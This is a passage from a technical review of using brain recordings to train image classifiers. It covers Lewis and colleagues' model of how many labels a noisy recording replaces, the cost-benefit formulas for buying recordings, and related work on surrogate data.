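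The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough check on that explanation. Gokce and colleagues report a noise ceiling for each dataset, an estimate of how much of the variation in the averaged test recordings is explainable. Applied to that ceiling and the number of test repeats, the formula gives the reliability of one reading, which can then be used to calculate the reliability of the training data. Both results are approximate because the ceilings are averages over many recording sites.

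| Recordings | Readings per training image | Estimated reliability in training | Gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in monkeys | 1 | 0.58 | Moderate |
| fMRI (Natural Scenes Dataset) | up to 3 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| fMRI (THINGS) | 1 | 0.08 | Among the largest |
| EEG (THINGS, second dataset) | 4 | 0.05 | Moderate |
| MEG (THINGS) | 1 | 0.04 | Among the largest |
| EEG (THINGS, first dataset) | 1 | 0.03–0.04 | None |

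MEG, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, gave one of the largest gains, even though its training data were hardly more reliable than the EEG data that gave none. The electrodes had by far the cleanest single readings but gave only a moderate gain. Reliability alone therefore doesn't predict which recordings will help, though noise may still explain why the first EEG dataset failed. The source of the recordings and how well their content suits the network must also matter.

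More aggressive training on the recordings lowered alignment. Gokce and colleagues' standard setting, 20 passes over the recordings with a small learning rate, raised alignment on the training dataset by 0.011. With 100 passes and a learning rate 50 times as high, alignment on the same dataset fell by 0.16. The test doesn't show whether the network fit the noise or was damaged by large updates, which can harm any trained network. In either case, developers would need to check alignment on held-out recordings to know when to stop training.

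## What a noisy reading is worth in ordinary training data

Brain recordings are expensive, so a developer who wants a better image classifier may do better to spend the money on more labelled images. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model, not real recordings, to work out how many labels a recording can replace. The model separates noise in the recordings from the problem of recording the wrong thing, which are hard to tell apart in experiments on mice and monkeys.

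### The model

There are four kinds of quantity:

- The input x is a list of d_x independent numbers, such as the pixels of an image, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The hidden features are d_ℓ weighted sums of the inputs. They include noise, because a brain's state varies from moment to moment.
- The recordings are mixtures of the hidden features, with measurement noise added.
- The task label is y = β·x plus noise with variance σ_y², where β is the list of true task weights.

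The recorded features respond to only d_ℓ directions in the space of inputs. If an image has 4,096 pixels and the features depend on 410 combinations of them, the image can change in 3,686 directions without affecting the recordings. The misalignment m is the length of the part of β that lies in those ignored directions. It is 0 if the recorded features contain everything the task needs. Misalignment can arise because the brain doesn't use information that matters for the task, or because the recording device misses the cells that carry that information.

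Lewis and colleagues analyse a method with two stages:

1. Fit a linear map from inputs to recordings that has to pass through d_ℓ intermediate numbers. This gives an estimate of the directions to which the brain responds.
2. Fit task weights to the labels, with an extra cost of λ times the squared length of the part of the weights outside those directions.

The first stage resembles Li and colleagues' denoiser because it keeps only what the inputs can predict. The second stage is ordinary regression on the labels when λ is 0, while a very large λ restricts the task weights to the directions found in the first stage. The finished model runs on inputs alone, without recordings.

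### How many labels one recording replaces

Suppose a developer has n_B recordings and n_T labels. The exchange rate ρ is the number of extra labels per recording that would give a model trained on labels alone the same error:

error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ·n_B)

The total value of the recordings, in labels, is v = ρ·n_B. When labels are plentiful, a short argument gives the formula:

1. With labels alone, the estimates of the d_x − d_ℓ weights in the ignored directions have a total squared error of about σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ)/n_T.
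2. Setting all these weights to zero would instead give an error of E = m² + (d_x − d_ℓ)δ/n_B. The m² is task weight that really does lie there. The rest is task weight that the first stage misplaced because the recordings were noisy, and δ measures how noisy they are.
3. The best λ combines the two. The result is as accurate for these weights as ordinary regression with σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ)/E extra labels.
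4. The other d_ℓ weights gain nothing, so the value for the whole task is smaller by a factor of (d_x − d_ℓ)/d_x.

Dividing by n_B gives Lewis and colleagues' exchange rate:

ρ = [(d_x − d_ℓ)/d_x] × σ_y² / [n_B·m²/(d_x − d_ℓ) + δ]

Recordings are more valuable when labels are noisy (a large σ_y²), because each label provides less information. They are also more valuable when the brain responds to few directions (a small d_ℓ), because this rules out more of the possible task weights. Each additional recording is worth less than the one before, because the misalignment term in the denominator grows with n_B while δ stays constant.

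When m is small and β has length 1, δ is roughly the variance of the noise in the hidden features plus a contribution from measurement noise. Recording from more channels reduces only the contribution from measurement noise, because all channels share the noise in the features.

### Noise can be averaged away, misalignment can't

With unlimited recordings, the total value tends to

σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ)² / (d_x·m²)

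The noise term δ has dropped out because enough recordings will show which directions the brain responds to, however noisy each one is. But if the task depends on different directions, more recordings only locate the wrong ones more precisely, so m limits how much any number of recordings can help.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with settings loosely based on fMRI. The inputs are images of 64 by 64 pixels, so d_x is 4,096, and d_ℓ is 410. There are 10,000 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, and one recording every two seconds. The image accounts for 40% of the variance in a single reading. With β of length 1 and m = 0.05, the recorded features capture 99.75% of the squared task weight. The labels have a signal-to-noise ratio a tenth of the recordings', which implies a σ_y² of 15. The ceiling is then

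15 × 3,686² / (4,096 × 0.05²) ≈ 19.9 million labels

If m doubles to 0.10, the ceiling falls to a quarter of this, about 5 million.

The same settings imply a δ of about 0.54. Measurement noise contributes only about 0.04 of that, because thousands of voxels pick up the same features. A much better scanner would therefore lower δ only slightly. The table shows how many labels the recordings are worth, calculated from the formula.

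| Hours of scanning | Value with δ = 0.54, m = 0.05 | With δ doubled | With m doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 million | 0.22 million | 0.42 million |
| 100 | 3.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 13.8 million | 10.6 million | 4.5 million |
| 10,000 | 19.1 million | 18.3 million | 4.9 million |
| Unlimited | 19.9 million | 19.9 million | 5.0 million |

With 10 hours of recordings, doubling the noise halves their value, while doubling the misalignment costs only about 5%. With 10,000 hours, doubling the noise costs 4% and doubling the misalignment costs 74%. Which problem a developer should fix first therefore depends on how many recordings there are. The value reaches half of its ceiling when

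n_B = (d_x − d_ℓ)δ / m²

In the original settings this is about 800,000 recordings, or 440 hours.

For a fixed amount of scanning time, repeating images is at best as good as using new ones in this model. With k repeats, δ falls by a factor of k, but so does the number of different images, so δ/n_B stays the same.

The contrast may help explain why reliability predicted so little in Gokce and colleagues' comparison, where some of the noisiest recordings gave the largest gains in alignment. That is only a guess, because nobody measured m for those recordings.

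### The share of labels saved

The values in the table assume that the developer already has far more labels than the recordings are worth. With fewer labels, the recordings replace a smaller number but a larger share. In the same settings with 1,000 hours of scanning, the argument above implies that a model trained on the recordings and 1 million labels would do as well as one trained on about 6.4 million labels alone, a saving of about 84%. The saving is 54% with 10 million labels and 12% with 100 million. It cannot exceed 90%, because even perfect recordings leave 410 of the 4,096 weights to learn from labels.

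Recordings should therefore be most useful where labels are scarce or very noisy. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics, arguing that neural data would help most with abilities that ordinary training data capture poorly, such as monitoring one's own mistakes or understanding other people. But its survey of large neuroimaging datasets found that most covered vision and language, which AI systems already handle well and for which other training data are plentiful. If the model of Lewis and colleagues is roughly right, most of these datasets are in areas where recordings add the least.

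### When recordings start to do harm

The exchange rate assumes that the developer chooses the best λ, which is

λ = σ_y²(d_x − d_ℓ) / (E·n_T)

The best penalty strength, λ, is inversely proportional to the number of labels, because a developer with more labels needs the recordings less. If the developer keeps λ fixed while adding labels, the penalty keeps pushing useful task weights toward zero, and the error levels off above what labels alone would eventually achieve. A fixed penalty becomes worse than no penalty once the number of labels has grown by a factor of about 2 + λ since the developer tuned it. With 1,000 hours of fMRI, the best λ for 1 million labels is about 15, and keeping that value is worse than using no penalty beyond about 17 million labels.

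Federer and colleagues found some experimental evidence that too much weight on recordings is harmful. Their classifier was most accurate when the term for matching the recordings was a tenth as large as the classification term, and larger weights made it less accurate. They varied the weight but not the number of labelled images, so this doesn't test whether the best weight shrinks as labels accumulate.

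The benefit of the recordings also depends on the test inputs. Lewis and colleagues found that, with many recordings and labels, all of the benefit comes from the directions the brain ignores. The model learns from the recordings to disregard those directions, which keeps it from fitting noise in them.

The model may therefore do worse when test inputs vary a lot along the part of β that the recordings missed, which the penalty has shrunk. If test inputs vary κ times as much along that direction as along the average ignored direction, the value of the recordings is multiplied by roughly 2 − κ. The recordings keep their full value at κ = 1, have no value at κ = 2, and do as much harm at κ = 3 as they do good at κ = 1. An attacker who knew the missed direction could construct inputs that vary this much along it.

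This harm occurs because the developer tuned λ on ordinary inputs. Someone who knew how the test inputs would vary could choose a smaller λ and still gain a little. The harm is also consistent with the finding that mouse recordings made classifiers more robust, since recordings usually become more valuable when the shift is toward directions the brain ignores. The exception is a shift concentrated on something the task needs and the recordings lack.

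### Whether to buy recordings

Let c_B be the cost of a recording and c_T the cost of a label. Lewis and colleagues define

F = (c_T/c_B) × [(d_x − d_ℓ)/d_x] × σ_y²/δ

The last two factors give the number of labels each of the earliest recordings is worth, before diminishing returns set in. Multiplying this number by c_T/c_B compares it with the number of labels the same money would buy. A developer with a large budget should buy some recordings only if F is above 1 and δ is positive.

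In the fMRI settings, an early recording is worth about 25 labels, so F falls below 1 when a recording costs more than 25 times as much as a label. Lewis and colleagues report that buying no recordings is already best at a cost ratio of 20. The difference hardly matters, because the formula gives a gain of only about 1% of the ceiling at that ratio. A label and a recording each take two seconds in these settings, so the ratio is the cost of an hour of scanning divided by the cost of an hour of labelling.

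Misalignment has almost no effect on F, but it has a large effect on how many recordings to buy. It pays to keep buying until the next recording is worth only what it costs, which happens at

n_B = (√F − 1)(d_x − d_ℓ)δ / m²

(The paper's main text gives a slightly different formula, which doesn't match the proof in its appendix.) The resulting gain equals the ceiling multiplied by (1 − 1/√F)². If a recording costs four times as much as a label, F is about 6.25, the best purchase is about 1.2 million recordings (660 hours), and the gain is equivalent to 7.2 million extra labels. If m is 0.10, F is nearly the same, but the purchase and the gain both fall to about a quarter of those amounts.

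The best number of recordings stops growing as the budget increases, so a developer with ten times as much money would do best to spend nearly all of the extra on labels. Lewis and colleagues conclude that recordings are worth buying only under narrow conditions, and then only as a small supplement.

Noise therefore matters more to a buyer than the ceiling suggests. It doesn't change the value of unlimited recordings, but averaging it away costs money, and if δ is large enough, even the first recording isn't worth buying.

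### Why unrelated recordings can help a little

If the recorded features have nothing to do with the task, m is 1, the full length of β. The ceiling in the fMRI settings is still about 50,000 labels in that case, far below 19.9 million.

The benefit comes from shrinkage. Estimates from noisy labels are too spread out on average, so pulling them slightly toward zero reduces their error, whichever directions the penalty covers. A developer could do better without any recordings by using ridge regression, which penalizes all the weights equally and is worth about 61,000 labels in the same settings. Lewis and colleagues compare their method only with regression that has no penalty, so a small part of the value they credit to recordings can be had without them. They suggest that shrinkage may explain why Federer and colleagues' classifier improved even when random data replaced the real recordings.

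When the recordings are unrelated to the task, δ is negative, so collecting more of them slightly reduces their value. This happens because a noisy estimate of the wrong directions overlaps with the right ones by chance, and more recordings remove that overlap.

A simpler problem shows that none of this is peculiar to brains. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study how to combine scarce data with plentiful data from a different source. In their basic example, a researcher estimates an average in d dimensions from real points with a variance of 1 in each dimension. There are also k surrogate points, equally noisy, whose true average is a distance b away. With the best weighting, the surrogate points are worth

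d / (b² + d/k)

real ones. Noise contributes d/k, which vanishes as k grows, and the mismatch b sets a ceiling of d/b². The surrogate points always help a little, even if b is very large. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a result from statistics: in three or more dimensions, pulling an estimate toward an arbitrary point by a well-chosen amount reduces its expected error.

Surrogate data can do more harm than good if it is weighted badly. With 200 real points in 100 dimensions, the expected squared error is 0.50. Adding 10,000 surrogate points with b = 1 raises the error to 0.97 if all points are weighted equally, but lowers it to 0.33 with the best weighting. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained neural networks to classify IMDB film reviews, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate. Weighted mixtures did better than either source alone, but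 unweighted mixtures could get worse as they added surrogate reviews. They also found that a held-out sample of real data was enough to choose a nearly optimal weight. A developer with brain recordings could probably choose λ in the same way, provided that the held-out inputs resemble those the model will meet in use.

### How far the model applies

Lewis and colleagues assume that every relationship is linear, that all inputs and noise follow normal distributions, and that the developer knows the number of hidden features. Real neurons and image classifiers are far from linear. The formula also applies only when there are more recordings than input dimensions, which rules out very small datasets.

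Simulating training at the scale of the fMRI example would have taken too much computation, so they checked the theory on a small version with eight inputs and five hidden features. The simulated and predicted values agreed closely, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real recordings.

The fMRI settings are also deliberately favourable. A σ_y² of 15 means that the input explains only about 6% of the variance in the labels, whereas people usually agree about what is in a photograph. The assumed alignment is probably even more favourable. If the recorded features captured 75% of the squared task weight instead of 99.75%, m would be 0.5 and the ceiling would fall from 19.9 million labels to about 200,000. Ten hours of scanning would then provide roughly three quarters of the most that recordings could contribute. The contrast between noise and misalignment is therefore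 more reliable than any particular label count.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that their theory could extend to distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, when the student gets only a partial and noisy view of the teacher's internal activity. The extension does not cover the penalties and rewards described earlier, because the model has no policy that adapts to the reading. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, and m does not change during training. Under reinforcement learning, m could in effect grow during training, and collecting more readings of the same kind would not prevent that growth.
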